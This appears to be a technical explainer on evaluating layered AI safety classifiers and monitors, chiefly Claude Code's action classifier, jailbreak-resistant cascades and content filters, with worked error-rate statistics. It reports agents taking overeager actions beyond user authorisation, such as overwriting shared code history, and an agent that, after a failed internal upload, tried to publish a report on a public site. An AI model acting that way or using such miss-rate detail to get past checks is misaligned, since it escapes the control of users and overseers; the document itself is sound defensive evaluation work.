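In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the first stage of Claude Code's action classifier and for the two stages together. It measured them on three sets of actions: 10,000 real actions from employees' ordinary work; 52 real "overeager" actions, where the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised; and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders.

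| Actions | Rate | Stage one | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 from real work | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The last column gives end-to-end rates. Someone who mistook the 0.4% for the second stage's own false positive rate and multiplied it by 8.5% would get 0.03%, less than a tenth of the true figure.

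Because this is an escalation pipeline, dividing the end-to-end rate by the first stage's rate gives the second stage's conditional rate. For benign actions, that rate is the 4.7% from the previous section, so the second stage clears more than 95% of the false alarms it receives.

For harmful actions, the calculation uses recall, which is 100% minus the miss rate. Recall on the overeager actions falls from 93.4% after the first stage to 83% after the second, and 83 ÷ 93.4 is about 89%. The second stage therefore lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage flagged. For the synthetic data leaks, recall falls from 98.2% to 94.3%, so the second stage lets through about 4% of the leaks it receives. These figures don't show how the second stage would judge the actions that the first stage allowed.

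The results for overeager actions are very uncertain because there were only 52 of them. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to 9 of 52, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% is harder to interpret, because missing 3 actions would give 5.8% and missing 4 would give 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain the figure, which might be an average over several runs. Either way, the second stage's 11% represents only five or six actions.

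The first stage's figure may also be optimistic, because Anthropic adjusted that stage to have higher recall than the second on these same 52 overeager actions. It may do somewhat worse on new ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger, such as a command that would overwrite shared work, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite their history. According to Anthropic, attempts to fix this by changing the prompt did more harm than good.

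The value of the second stage depends on how common harmful actions are and how much damage they do. At the published rates, it prevents 810 needless blocks per 10,000 benign actions and lets through about 10 more of every 100 overeager ones. Anthropic recommends the system to people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts, but not as a replacement for careful human review of critical infrastructure. Anthropic's later test with 1,053 paid testers used different commands, so its 89% recall doesn't show that the classifier has improved since March.

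### Predicting a cascade's accuracy

Engineers often call a sequence of increasingly expensive classifiers a cascade. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, give a formula for its accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct:

Cascade accuracy = first stage's accuracy + escalated share × second stage's advantage on escalated cases

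The cascade's advantage over the first stage alone is the second stage's accuracy minus the first stage's on the escalated cases. The formula holds because the cascade gives the same answers as the first stage on all other cases. It applies whether the first stage passes on only uncertain cases or everything it flags.

Rafe and Das tested it on a task in which a virtual assistant must sort each request into one of 150 categories. A small model was right on 86.3% of 600 requests, and a more expensive model was right on 91.3%. In the cascade, the small model sent the quarter of requests about which it was least confident to the more expensive model, and the cascade was right on 92.7%.

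The models differ by 5 points overall. If that difference also applied to the escalated quarter of requests, the cascade would gain only 1.25 points over the small model and reach about 87.6%. It gained 6.4 points instead, so the expensive model's advantage on the escalated requests was about 26 points. The small model was passing on many of the requests it would have got wrong.

The cascade can also be more accurate than the expensive model, but only if the small model does better than the expensive one on the requests it keeps. In this test, the cascade got 8 more of the 600 requests right than the expensive model alone, a gain of 1.3 points. The 95% interval for that gain runs from −0.7 to 2.8 points, so the cascade may not be more accurate. The evidence for savings is firmer, since the cascade cost 43% as much as the expensive model. However, the small model had trained on data from the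 same benchmark, so similar savings might not appear on an unfamiliar task. Another small model, without that training, passed 56% of its requests to the same expensive model. Its cascade cost 8% more than using the expensive model for everything and was no more accurate.

A safety system's overall accuracy can hide a serious loss of recall. Suppose Claude Code's agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are overeager and the rest benign. At the published rates, the second stage corrects about 809 false alarms and adds about one miss. Accuracy rises from 91.5% to 99.6%, even though the miss rate more than doubles.

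The remedy is to apply the formula to harmful and benign cases separately. On harmful cases, accuracy is the same as recall. In a plain escalation pipeline, the first stage is right about every harmful case it escalates, so the second stage can only match it or do worse. The first stage is wrong about every benign case it escalates, so there the second stage can only match it or do better. In a pipeline that escalates only uncertain cases, the second stage can also improve recall, because it can catch harmful cases that the first stage would narrowly have allowed.

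### Testing the cascade as one system

Developers can avoid predicting the overlap by testing the complete cascade. Cunningham and colleagues did this for the systems that protect Anthropic's models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In their final system, a probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The system decides those cases using a weighted average of both scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Because the second classifier never decides a case alone, its stand-alone recall wouldn't predict how the system behaves.

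The system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in its shadow run, which is about 0.9% of what the probe escalates. The researchers measured protection against attacks by having people try to defeat each complete system. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
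|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| First two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final cascade has the lowest rate of successful attacks, and its checks need about an eighth of the computation of the first cascade's. The evidence that it is more robust is weak, however. At the first cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one in the final cascade is unsurprising. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments to attackers partway through the series. The test does capture any tendency of the two stages to fail together, because an attack counted only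 if it got past the whole system.

Kramár and colleagues evaluated their Gemini cascade on fixed sets of prompts about cyberattacks and combined its errors into a single weighted score. The score counts a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss, and a false positive on a benign security question that resembles an attack less than half as much as a miss. By this measure, the probe they selected had an error of 2.64% by itself, and the Gemini 2.5 Flash language model had an error of 2.04%. Combining them lowered the error further, though with the wide error bars mentioned earlier, and one cascade had a lower error than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

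The researchers used the test results to find the best share of prompts to pass on, so the best cascade looks slightly better than it would on new data. Rafe and Das avoided this by choosing their thresholds on separate cases.

The weights also make the score a poor guide to recall. Flash has a weighted error of about 2% even though it misses 8.6% of short, direct attack prompts and 20.7% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. A cascade could lower this error mainly by blocking less ordinary traffic, without catching any more of those attacks.

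## Choosing the comparison and the outcome to measure

People usually compare two safety systems to make a decision, such as whether to buy a new classifier, and different decisions need different rates. *Targeted test evaluation*, a framework for studies of diagnostic accuracy, calls for medical researchers to state a new test's role before they collect data. The test could replace an existing one, run before it to decide who needs the existing test (triage), run after it to improve accuracy (an add-on), or create a new pathway, such as screening for a disease that nobody currently screens for.

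Operators of safety classifiers make similar decisions, and they also remove stages, reorder them and move thresholds.

| Decision | What to compare | Rate that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a stage | The system with the old stage and with the new one, on the same cases | End-to-end recall and false positive rate |
| Add a stage | The system with and without it | Change in the end-to-end rates |
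| Remove a stage | The system with and without it, with the later stages judging what the removed stage used to stop | Change in the end-to-end rates |
| Reorder stages | Both orders, on the same cases | Share of cases that reach each stage, plus the end-to-end rates if any stage alters the text |
| Move a threshold | The system at both settings | End-to-end recall and false positive rate |
| Choose a classifier to run by itself | The candidates, on all cases | Stand-alone rates |

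Using the wrong rate can greatly misstate the effect of adding or removing a stage, as the filter and guard from the earlier examples show. A company that adds the guard behind the filter in an any-block pipeline catches only 80 more of the 1,000 harmful requests. If it later removes the filter, it loses only 40 catches, because the guard would stop 760 of the 800 requests that the filter stops now. Someone who looked only at the filter's log, which records 800 catches, would expect a much bigger loss. For either decision, the company also needs to do the same calculation for benign requests.

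The medical guidance *Addressing the need for economic modelling* advises researchers to state how they combine several tests (a positive result on any test, or on all of them). If the results are strongly correlated, it suggests reporting the correlation and discussing whether to drop a test as redundant.

The threshold of an early stage needs particular care, because moving it changes what later stages receive. If Claude Code's first stage flagged 12% of benign actions instead of 8.5%, the second stage would receive another 350 of every 10,000 benign actions. The second stage's 4.7% false positive rate might not hold for those additional actions.

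### When the conditional rate is the right one

The conditional rate is a poor way to compare classifiers in different systems, but it is useful for running a single system.

Conditional recall is useful for tuning the last stage while the earlier stages stay fixed. In an escalation pipeline whose first stage catches 80% of harmful cases, raising the second stage's conditional recall from 90% to 95% raises the system's recall from 72% to 76%. Any two settings of the second stage rank the same way on conditional recall and system recall, so the engineer can compare them using only the cases that reach that stage.

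The average processing time a stage adds per request also depends on the share of requests that reach it, multiplied by the time it spends on each one. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited CASCADE, their own system for detecting hostile instructions in text on its way to an AI model and its tools. In one configuration, a language model reviewed 33% of requests and took about 2.5 seconds over each, adding an average of roughly 0.8 seconds per request. This average is useful for deciding how much hardware to buy, but hardly any single request is delayed by that amount, since a third wait 2.5 seconds and most of the others finish in a few hundredths of a second.

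The number of flagged cases determines how much work human reviewers have, and the share that are false alarms determines how much of that work is wasted. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) examined alarms from several monitors that check whether an AI agent's run is safe, and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were on safe runs. The share would be higher on live traffic, where unsafe runs are probably rarer than in test sets.

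When reviewers are scarce, false alarms can also reduce the number of harmful conversations they find. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful and reviewers have time to check 100. Classifier P flags 90 harmful conversations and 400 benign ones, while classifier Q flags 70 harmful and 30 benign. Reviewers who check 100 of P's 490 flags at random will find about 18 harmful conversations. With Q, they can check every flag and find all 70 harmful conversations it flagged. *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained* (Bouttell and Hawkins, 2021) reaches the same conclusion about COVID-19 testing. In the paper's model, a rapid test with few false positives lets laboratories identify more infections when they can't run enough PCR tests.

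### Harmful responses per response shown and per request

A safety rate can have the right numerator and still rank two systems wrongly. Suppose systems X and Y each receive the same 1,000 requests:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Responses shown | 900 | 500 |
| Harmful responses shown | 9 | 6 |
| Harmful share of responses shown | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Harmful responses per request | 0.9% | 0.6% |

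Y shows users fewer harmful responses than X, but it looks worse when harmful responses are measured as a share of all responses shown. Y withholds 400 more responses than X, so it shows 44% fewer in total. It shows only 3 fewer harmful responses, a 33% reduction, so its rate is higher.

A reader who wants to know how likely an answer on the screen is to be harmful needs the rate per response shown. An operator choosing between X and Y needs the rate per request, because the number of requests doesn't depend on which system the operator picks. The operator also needs to compare how many harmless responses each system shows (891 for X and 494 for Y), because a system that blocked everything would have a perfect rate per request.

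The same problem affects one of Anthropic's comparisons between Claude Code's classifier and manual approval. Among coding sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the pipeline flagged each kind. If it flagged 1% of manually approved sessions and 3% of classifier sessions, Anthropic would have found such harm in 0.063% of all manually approved sessions and 0.072% of all classifier sessions, reversing the order.

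### Filtering the input, the response or both

In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), Hu, Park and colleagues from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire compared whole systems by what users finally see. They used two main measures, both with all incoming requests as the denominator:

- Usefulness is the share of requests that end with a response that the system shows and that is both harmless and relevant.
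- Harmful Exposure is the share that end with a harmful response on the user's screen.

Their main test set has 1,250 single-turn conversations in English. Trained annotators wrote the prompts, which cover sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm at several levels of severity. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them, and people then labelled every prompt and response. The team counted a text as harmful if its severity was medium or high, and set the filter, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, to the same level.

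One configuration checks the user's input, another checks the model's response, and a third checks both. All three block anything the filter flags. A fourth checks only the response and tries to rewrite it if the filter flags it. The filter then checks the new version once, and the system blocks it if the filter flags it again.

| Configuration | Useful responses | Harmful responses shown | Requests blocked | Harmful share of responses shown |
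|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 1,175 (94.00%) | 46 (3.68%) | 0 | 3.68% |
| Input only | 598 (47.84%) | 16 (1.28%) | 622 (49.76%) | 2.55% |
| Response only | 1,071 (85.68%) | 30 (2.40%) | 120 (9.60%) | 2.65% |
| Input and response | 573 (45.84%) | 12 (0.96%) | 651 (52.08%) | 2.00% |
| Response with rewriting | 1,188 (95.04%) | 30 (2.40%) | 3 (0.24%) | 2.41% |

The last column has a real example of the X and Y reversal. Rewriting looks slightly safer than input filtering when measured per response shown (2.41% harmful against 2.55%), but it shows more harmful responses in total (30 against 16).

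The team also tested a stricter setting, lowering the threshold for both the filter and the definition of harm to include low-severity content. In this setting, adding an input filter to the response filter cut the harmful responses shown from 46 to 27, but raised the harmful share of responses shown from 6.23% to 7.20%. An extra filter that only blocks can't add harmful responses, so the higher share misleadingly makes the system look less safe.

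Hu and colleagues suggest that each operator set a ceiling on Harmful Exposure and choose the most useful configuration that doesn't exceed it. Among the three configurations that only block, this means filtering responses if the ceiling is at least 2.40%, inputs if it is between 1.28% and 2.40%, and both if it is between 0.96% and 1.28%. None of the three meets a ceiling below 0.96%. These cut-offs are uncertain because they come from small counts. For example, the 95% interval for the 2.40% figure runs from 1.69% to 3.41%.

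The big difference in Usefulness between filtering inputs and filtering responses depends heavily on how the team defined Usefulness. A refusal counts as useful if it acknowledges what the user asked for, but a standard block message never counts. The models replied safely to 94% of the harmful prompts, and many of those replies counted as useful but would have been lost with an input filter. Of the 622 requests that the input filter blocked, 581 had harmful prompts, and these account for at least 536 of the 577 useful responses lost to the filter.

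An operator who is content to block harmful prompts with a standard message may care more about how many safe prompts are blocked. Of the 632 safe prompts, filtering inputs blocked 41, filtering responses blocked 26, and filtering both blocked 65. The study divides these by all 1,250 requests and reports end-to-end false positive rates of 3.28%, 2.08% and 5.20%. As shares of the safe prompts alone, they are 6.5%, 4.1% and 10.3%. Response filtering still does best, but by much less than on Usefulness.

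Rewriting recovered 117 of the 120 responses that would otherwise have been blocked, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant. Most of the 117 were refusals, because the system sent 83 of the 120 to be replaced with a refusal tailored to the prompt and 37 to be rewritten as answers. One refusal counted as useful even though it replaced a longer, factual rebuttal of a claim that Hindus are less intelligent. Some new responses about self-harm left out crisis helplines that the originals had included. The 30 harmful responses remained because the filter never flagged them, so the system never tried to rewrite them.

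The team repeated the comparison with 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of messages to a chatbot. GPT-5 wrote the responses, a different public filter checked them, and language models did the labelling.

| Configuration | Useful responses | Harmful responses shown | Requests blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 5,416 (95.79%) | 75 (1.33%) | 0 |
| Input only | 4,767 (84.31%) | 16 (0.28%) | 726 (12.84%) |
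| Response only | 5,233 (92.55%) | 35 (0.62%) | 230 (4.07%) |
| Input and response | 4,704 (83.20%) | 11 (0.19%) | 794 (14.04%) |
| Response with rewriting | 5,427 (95.99%) | 35 (0.62%) | 28 (0.50%) |

The configurations rank in the same order, which makes it less likely that the first result is specific to one filter or one set of prompts. The differences in Usefulness are much smaller, partly because only 13% of these prompts are toxic, while 49% of those in the first set are harmful. The filter's developers trained it on about half of the ToxicChat prompts, but the order was the same on the other half.

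The choice appears to matter even less on ordinary traffic. When the team replayed 150,454 production inputs from two days, filtering only responses, instead of both inputs and responses, reduced blocked safe prompts from about 178 to 140 and raised harmful responses shown from about 118 to 120. Privacy rules prevented people from reading this traffic, so the labels come from an automatic grader that nobody could check. The replay also had no relevance labels, so it can't measure the effect on Usefulness.

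Hu and colleagues warn that their ranking may not apply to other models, languages, longer conversations or agents. They used the same filter in every position, although both filters they tested were designed mainly for short texts that resemble prompts. Checking the response also means delaying it or retracting it partway through, and the study didn't measure the total delay for users. A check on an agent's final response can come too late, for example after the agent has deleted a file.

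A later check can raise more false alarms for agents, although it raised fewer in the chat study. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested checks on agents that carry out physical tasks. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, raised false alarms on 2.68% of safe tasks when it ran at the perception stage and on 18.39% when it checked the agent's plan. The researchers suggest that the action verbs in a detailed plan look risky out of context.

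### Deciding what counts as a block

Systems often have outcomes besides allowing or denying a request, and evaluators have to decide how to count them. CASCADE, for example, can also refer a request to a person. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran it on 3,479 malicious texts and 1,521 benign ones. Without the language-model reviewer, it allowed 1,525 of the 5,000 texts, referred 3,424 and denied 51.

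| | If referrals count as positives | If only denials do |
|---|---:|---:|
| False positive rate | 178/1,521 (11.70%) | 23/1,521 (1.51%) |
| Recall | 3,297/3,479 (94.77%) | 28/3,479 (0.80%) |

The left column gives the system's final rates if the human reviewers reject everything they receive, and the right column gives the rates if they approve everything. With real reviewers, the false positive rate would be between 1.51% and 11.70%. The audit didn't test any reviewers, so it can't narrow that range.

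Counting referrals as false positives can reverse a comparison. A separate set of rules, which can only allow or deny, had a false positive rate of 6.05% on the same texts. CASCADE's rate is nearly twice that if referrals count and a quarter of it if they don't.

Counting referrals and denials together as positives can hide a difference completely. Turning on the language-model reviewer converted 1,492 referrals into denials, which cut the share of traffic sent to people from 68.5% to 38.6%. When only denials counted as positives, recall rose from 0.80% to 42.28% and the false positive rate from 1.51% to 4.73%. Neither rate changed when referrals counted too. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş therefore recommend publishing the number of cases with each final outcome, along with the referral rate and the precision of denials. Their rates probably wouldn't hold elsewhere, since 70% of the texts are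 malicious and they developed the system on the same collection.

Agents complicate the measurement further because they can try again after a block. Claude Code tells the agent why an action was denied and instructs it to look for a safer approach. According to Anthropic, a false positive then usually leads to a single retry. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, tests the same guard on single actions and in full tasks. It scores only the guard's verdict on single actions, while in full tasks the agent receives the guard's feedback and proposes a different action.

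A correct block can also prevent useful work. In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers classified the effects of a guard on 300 runs of a coding agent. In 55 runs, the agent failed to finish harmless work that it could have done, and the researchers identify agents that give up too early after a block as the main remaining problem. The share of tasks that the agent completes would reflect this loss, but a false positive rate per action would not include it when the blocked action was harmful.

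### Rates per action, per request and per session

A small error rate per action can become a large one per session, because a long session gives a classifier many chances to make a mistake. If each benign action has a probability *p* of a false block, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false block in *n* actions is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Claude Code's published false positive rate is 0.4% per action.

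| Benign actions in a session | Chance of at least one false block |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 3.9% |
| 50 | 18.2% |
| 100 | 33.0% |
| 200 | 55.1% |
| 500 | 86.5% |

The independence assumption probably makes these figures too high. A classifier that wrongly blocks a command will often block a similar one a minute later, so false blocks tend to cluster in the same sessions. A session of 100 actions has 0.4 false blocks on average whether they cluster or not. If affected sessions had four each, 10% of sessions would be affected, not 33%. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same point about repeated checks on an image generator. Adding up the error rates of all the checks gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one error, here 40%, but the real chance can be far lower when neighbouring checks tend to give the same result.

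The consequences of a false block depend on how the product handles repeated blocks. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and stops if no user is available to ask. If errors are independent, the chance that three given consecutive benign actions are all falsely blocked is about one in 16 million. But errors may cluster, because the agent's second attempt may resemble its first, and clustering makes three false blocks in a row more likely. An operator who runs agents overnight may care more about how often sessions stop than about how often they contain a false block.

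Some companies measure sessions directly. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial by Claude Code's classifier, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing down legitimate work. The figure isn't enough to show that, because it includes both correct and mistaken denials. Checking it against the 0.4% per action would also require knowing how long the sessions were.

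Misses accumulate in the same way, but their effect depends on how many actions an attacker or careless agent must get through to cause harm. At Claude Code's 17% miss rate for overeager actions, an agent that attempts three has a 43% chance of getting at least one through, again assuming independence. If harm requires all three to get through, the chance is 0.5%.

Even "one action" needs a definition. Anthropic treats several shell commands joined into one line as a single action. Another product might count each command separately, which would give it a larger denominator for the same work.

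A developer who wants to limit false alarms per session can set the threshold based on whole sessions from the start. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for a monitor that predicts whether an agent's run will fail. It defines the false alarm rate as the probability that a successful run triggers an alarm at any step, however long the run is. The method takes a sample of successful runs, records the highest alarm score in each, and sets the threshold so that only a small share of those scores exceed it, with a margin for the limited sample. The same procedure would work for a safety classifier with a sample of harmless sessions. Because it uses whole runs, it doesn't require errors at different steps to be independent.

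Using the maximum score also requires less data than giving each check its own share of the permitted error. For 18 checks and a 5% limit, *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* calculates a minimum of 19 harmless runs with the maximum score and 359 with equal shares. Sadhuka and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee, that the threshold itself will meet the limit with a chosen level of confidence. For a 5% limit and 95% confidence, their formula requires at least 59 runs.

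The sessions used to set the threshold should resemble those in which the classifier will run. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested detectors on about 1,000 ordinary conversations with 2 to 16 user messages each. One detector falsely flagged 11.6% of them with a threshold set on one version of the paper's benchmark, and 20.0% with a threshold set on a paraphrased version.

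## Getting evidence on the cases a stage never saw

A later stage's log has no verdicts on the cases that never reached it. These cases are usually a small share of traffic in an any-block pipeline and most of the traffic in an escalation pipeline. To measure the later stage's stand-alone rate or its overlap with the earlier stage, an operator has to find out how the later stage would classify them.

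There are four main designs, listed here from the strongest to the weakest:

| Design | What the later stage judges | What the design can estimate | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed evaluation | Every case in a fixed, labelled set | All the rates, for any order of stages | The set may not resemble live traffic |
| Shadow run | Every live case | Stand-alone block rate and overlap on live traffic | Most live cases have no labels |
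| Random sample of held-back cases | Its usual cases and a random share of the rest | The same, with more sampling error | A small sample can miss rare disagreements |
| Ordinary logs | Only its usual cases | Conditional and end-to-end block rates | Stand-alone rates only within a range |

A crossed evaluation is better than a shadow run except for learning how often a classifier would block live traffic. A shadow run is better for that because few test sets have the same mix of cases as live traffic.

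### Crossed evaluation on a fixed set

A crossed evaluation has five steps:

1. Collect the cases and label each one as harmful or benign, without looking at any classifier's verdict.
2. Save everything that each classifier needs to see, such as the prompt, the model's response or the agent's earlier actions.
3. Run every classifier on every case, whatever the others decided.
4. Record each verdict and score, including any failure to give a verdict.
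5. Count each combination of verdicts, separately for harmful and benign cases.

Yang's test of 560 harmful actions followed this design, so its counts give the Opus judge's recall when it runs after either the rules or the Haiku judge. Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers also had the testers and the classifier judge the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Only the text of the permission prompt was fake, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

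That test also exposed a limit of fixed sets when one stage is a person. Anthropic reports that the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A test that showed people isolated commands would probably have overestimated how well they do late in a session.

A crossed evaluation is harder to run when an earlier stage affects what a later stage receives. If an input filter blocks a prompt, the output filter has no response to classify. The evaluator has to generate one with the input filter switched off, using the same model and settings as the live system.

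Agents are harder still, because an agent that meets an obstacle tries something else. In one session at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, which the classifier blocked. A denial can also lead the agent to try something else, and its next action may be safer or more dangerous than the one denied.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions to test Claude Code's classifier. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence about the two versions' verdicts on the same actions, but saved actions can't show what the agent would have done after a block.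 To measure that, an evaluator has to run whole tasks under each configuration, several times each because agents vary, and compare how the tasks end.

### When the guarded model refuses first

A model's own refusals can leave a later safeguard with almost no answers to check. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested safeguards that check commercial language models' answers to biology questions. Each safeguard could allow a draft answer, remove details from it or replace it with a refusal. The test prompts came in pairs on matched topics, one benign and one risky. A prompt that the model refused never reached the safeguard.

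| Model | Pairs | Risky prompts that reached the safeguard | Benign prompts that reached it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | 0 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new pairs | 104 | 12 | 73 |

On the 47 pairs, Opus 4.5 refused every risky prompt. The system as a whole therefore stopped 100% of them, but the safeguard received none, so its own recall is unknown (0 out of 0). On the new pairs, a safeguard that scores wording and formatting stopped 3 of the 12 risky prompts it received, or 25%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 57%. Opus did not refuse these 12 prompts, so they may not resemble the 92 that it refused.

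Outside researchers can't switch off a provider's refusals. They can use another model's draft answers instead, but then the safeguard evaluates different text. In an earlier round of the study, Mahato removed one feature at a time from a safeguard that scored both the prompt and the draft. Removing its check for numbered steps in the draft changed 37.3% of its decisions, while removing any single prompt feature changed fewer than 1%. Such a safeguard might treat two models' answers to the same question very differently.

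A safeguard can also fail to give a usable verdict on a case that reaches it. In another part of the study, a Gemini model acted as the safeguard for 2,248 saved records. The guarded models had refused 503 of the requests and produced no draft for 9, which left 1,736 to judge. In 72 of those, the safeguard's reply did not follow the required format, leaving 1,664 usable verdicts.

The 72 were not a random sample, so ignoring them would not be reasonable. Behind OpenAI's o4-mini model, the safeguard gave unreadable verdicts on 11 of the 47 risky prompts and on none of the benign prompts paired with them. Mahato's main measure is selectivity, the share of risky prompts on which the system intervenes minus the share of benign ones. Among the readable verdicts, the system intervened on 13 more risky prompts than benign ones.

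| Treatment of the 11 unreadable verdicts | Calculation | Selectivity (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drop those pairs | 13/36 | 36.1 |
| Count all 11 as allowed | 13/47 | 27.7 |
| Count all 11 as interventions | 24/47 | 51.1 |

The last two rows are the lowest and highest values possible given the missing verdicts. Setting every missing verdict the same way gives these limits here because only risky prompts had missing verdicts. If some benign prompts had missing verdicts too, this method would give too narrow a range. The lowest selectivity would then come from counting the risky prompts with missing verdicts as allowed and the benign ones as interventions, and the highest from doing the reverse.

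### Shadow runs and random samples of held-back cases

In a shadow run of a later stage, the operator has to copy each live case before an earlier stage can remove it. Otherwise the shadow run misses the same cases as the ordinary log.

The number of extra verdicts a shadow run needs from B depends on how the stages are arranged. In the invented example of 1,000 requests, an any-block pipeline already sends B the 700 that A allowed, so a shadow run needs only 300 more. In an escalation pipeline it needs 700 more, which cancels the reduction in calls to B that escalation was meant to achieve.

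An operator can also run the classifier later on stored cases, as Hu and colleagues did with two days of production inputs. This works only for automated stages. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that once a person has decided a case with an AI system's help, nobody can observe how they would have decided it without that help. People may also rely on impressions that were never logged.

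Sampling requires the later stage to judge fewer extra cases than a full shadow run does. Each case that would normally bypass that stage has, say, a one in ten chance of being sent to it anyway. The system records the result, but it doesn't affect the user's request. In the escalation pipeline, B would then judge about 70 of the 700 requests that A allowed. If B would block 10 of them, the estimate for all 700 is 100. Adding the 150 that B blocked among A's flags gives 250 of 1,000, or 25%, which is B's true stand-alone rate. By chance, the sample might instead contain 7 or 13 requests that B would block, and the estimate would be 22% or 28%.

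The draw has to be random. If engineers pick the cases that look interesting, they can't multiply the result by ten.

Neither design shows how users would react to being blocked. When the shadow classifier would have stopped a request, the user still gets an answer, and so doesn't try the rewordings that a real block might have prompted.

### What ordinary logs leave open

With ordinary logs alone, an operator can still find the limits of a stage's stand-alone rate by counting every case the stage never saw as allowed, then counting them all as blocked, as with unreadable verdicts. B's stand-alone block rate is between 15% and 85% based on the escalation pipeline's logs, and between 10% and 40% based on the any-block pipeline's logs. The width of the range is always the share of cases that the stage never saw.

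Of 10,000 benign actions, Claude Code's second stage receives 850 and blocks 40 of them. The other 9,150 never reach it, so its stand-alone false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.4%, if it would allow all of those, to 91.9% (9,190 of 10,000), if it would block them all.

The same calculation works far better for recall, because the first stage lets few harmful actions bypass the second.

| Stand-alone rate of Claude Code's second stage | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
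|---|---:|---:|
| False positive rate, real work | 0.4% | 91.9% |
| Recall, overeager actions | 83% | 89.6% |
| Recall, synthetic data leaks | 94.3% | 96.1% |

These ranges ignore sampling error, which is considerable for the 52 overeager actions.

The true false positive rate is probably close to the bottom of its range. The first stage leans towards blocking, so the second would rarely block what the first allowed. A small sample would be enough to confirm this. If Anthropic ran the second stage on a random 300 of the 9,150 actions the first stage allowed and it blocked none, the upper end of the range would drop from 91.9% to about 1.3%, with 95% confidence.

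Anthropic took the 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes any that nobody noticed. If unnoticed actions are also harder for the classifier to recognise, its recall on all overeager actions is below 83%. Running the classifier more times on the same set can't fix this problem with the recall figures.

### Estimating recall from a few labels on unflagged cases

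Reviewers usually check what a classifier flags and little else. Medical researchers call this partial verification, and call the error it causes verification bias.

Suppose a classifier flags 500 of 10,000 requests. Reviewers label all 500 and find that 100 are harmful. They also label a random 950 of the 9,500 unflagged requests and find 5 harmful ones.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---:|---:|
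| Requests | 500 | 9,500 |
| Labelled | 500 | 950 |
| Harmful among those labelled | 100 | 5 |
| Estimated harmful among all | 100 | 50 |

Using only the labelled requests gives a recall of 100/105, or 95%. But each labelled request in the right-hand column represents ten requests, so the 5 misses represent about 50, and the corrected recall is 100/150, or 67%. The correction also lowers the false positive rate, from 400/1,345 (30%) to 400/9,850 (4%).

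Begg and Greenes published this correction for medical tests in 1983. In general:

Corrected recall = harmful flagged ÷ (harmful flagged + misses found × unflagged cases ÷ unflagged cases labelled)

Precision needs no correction, because it concerns only flagged requests and reviewers labelled all of those.

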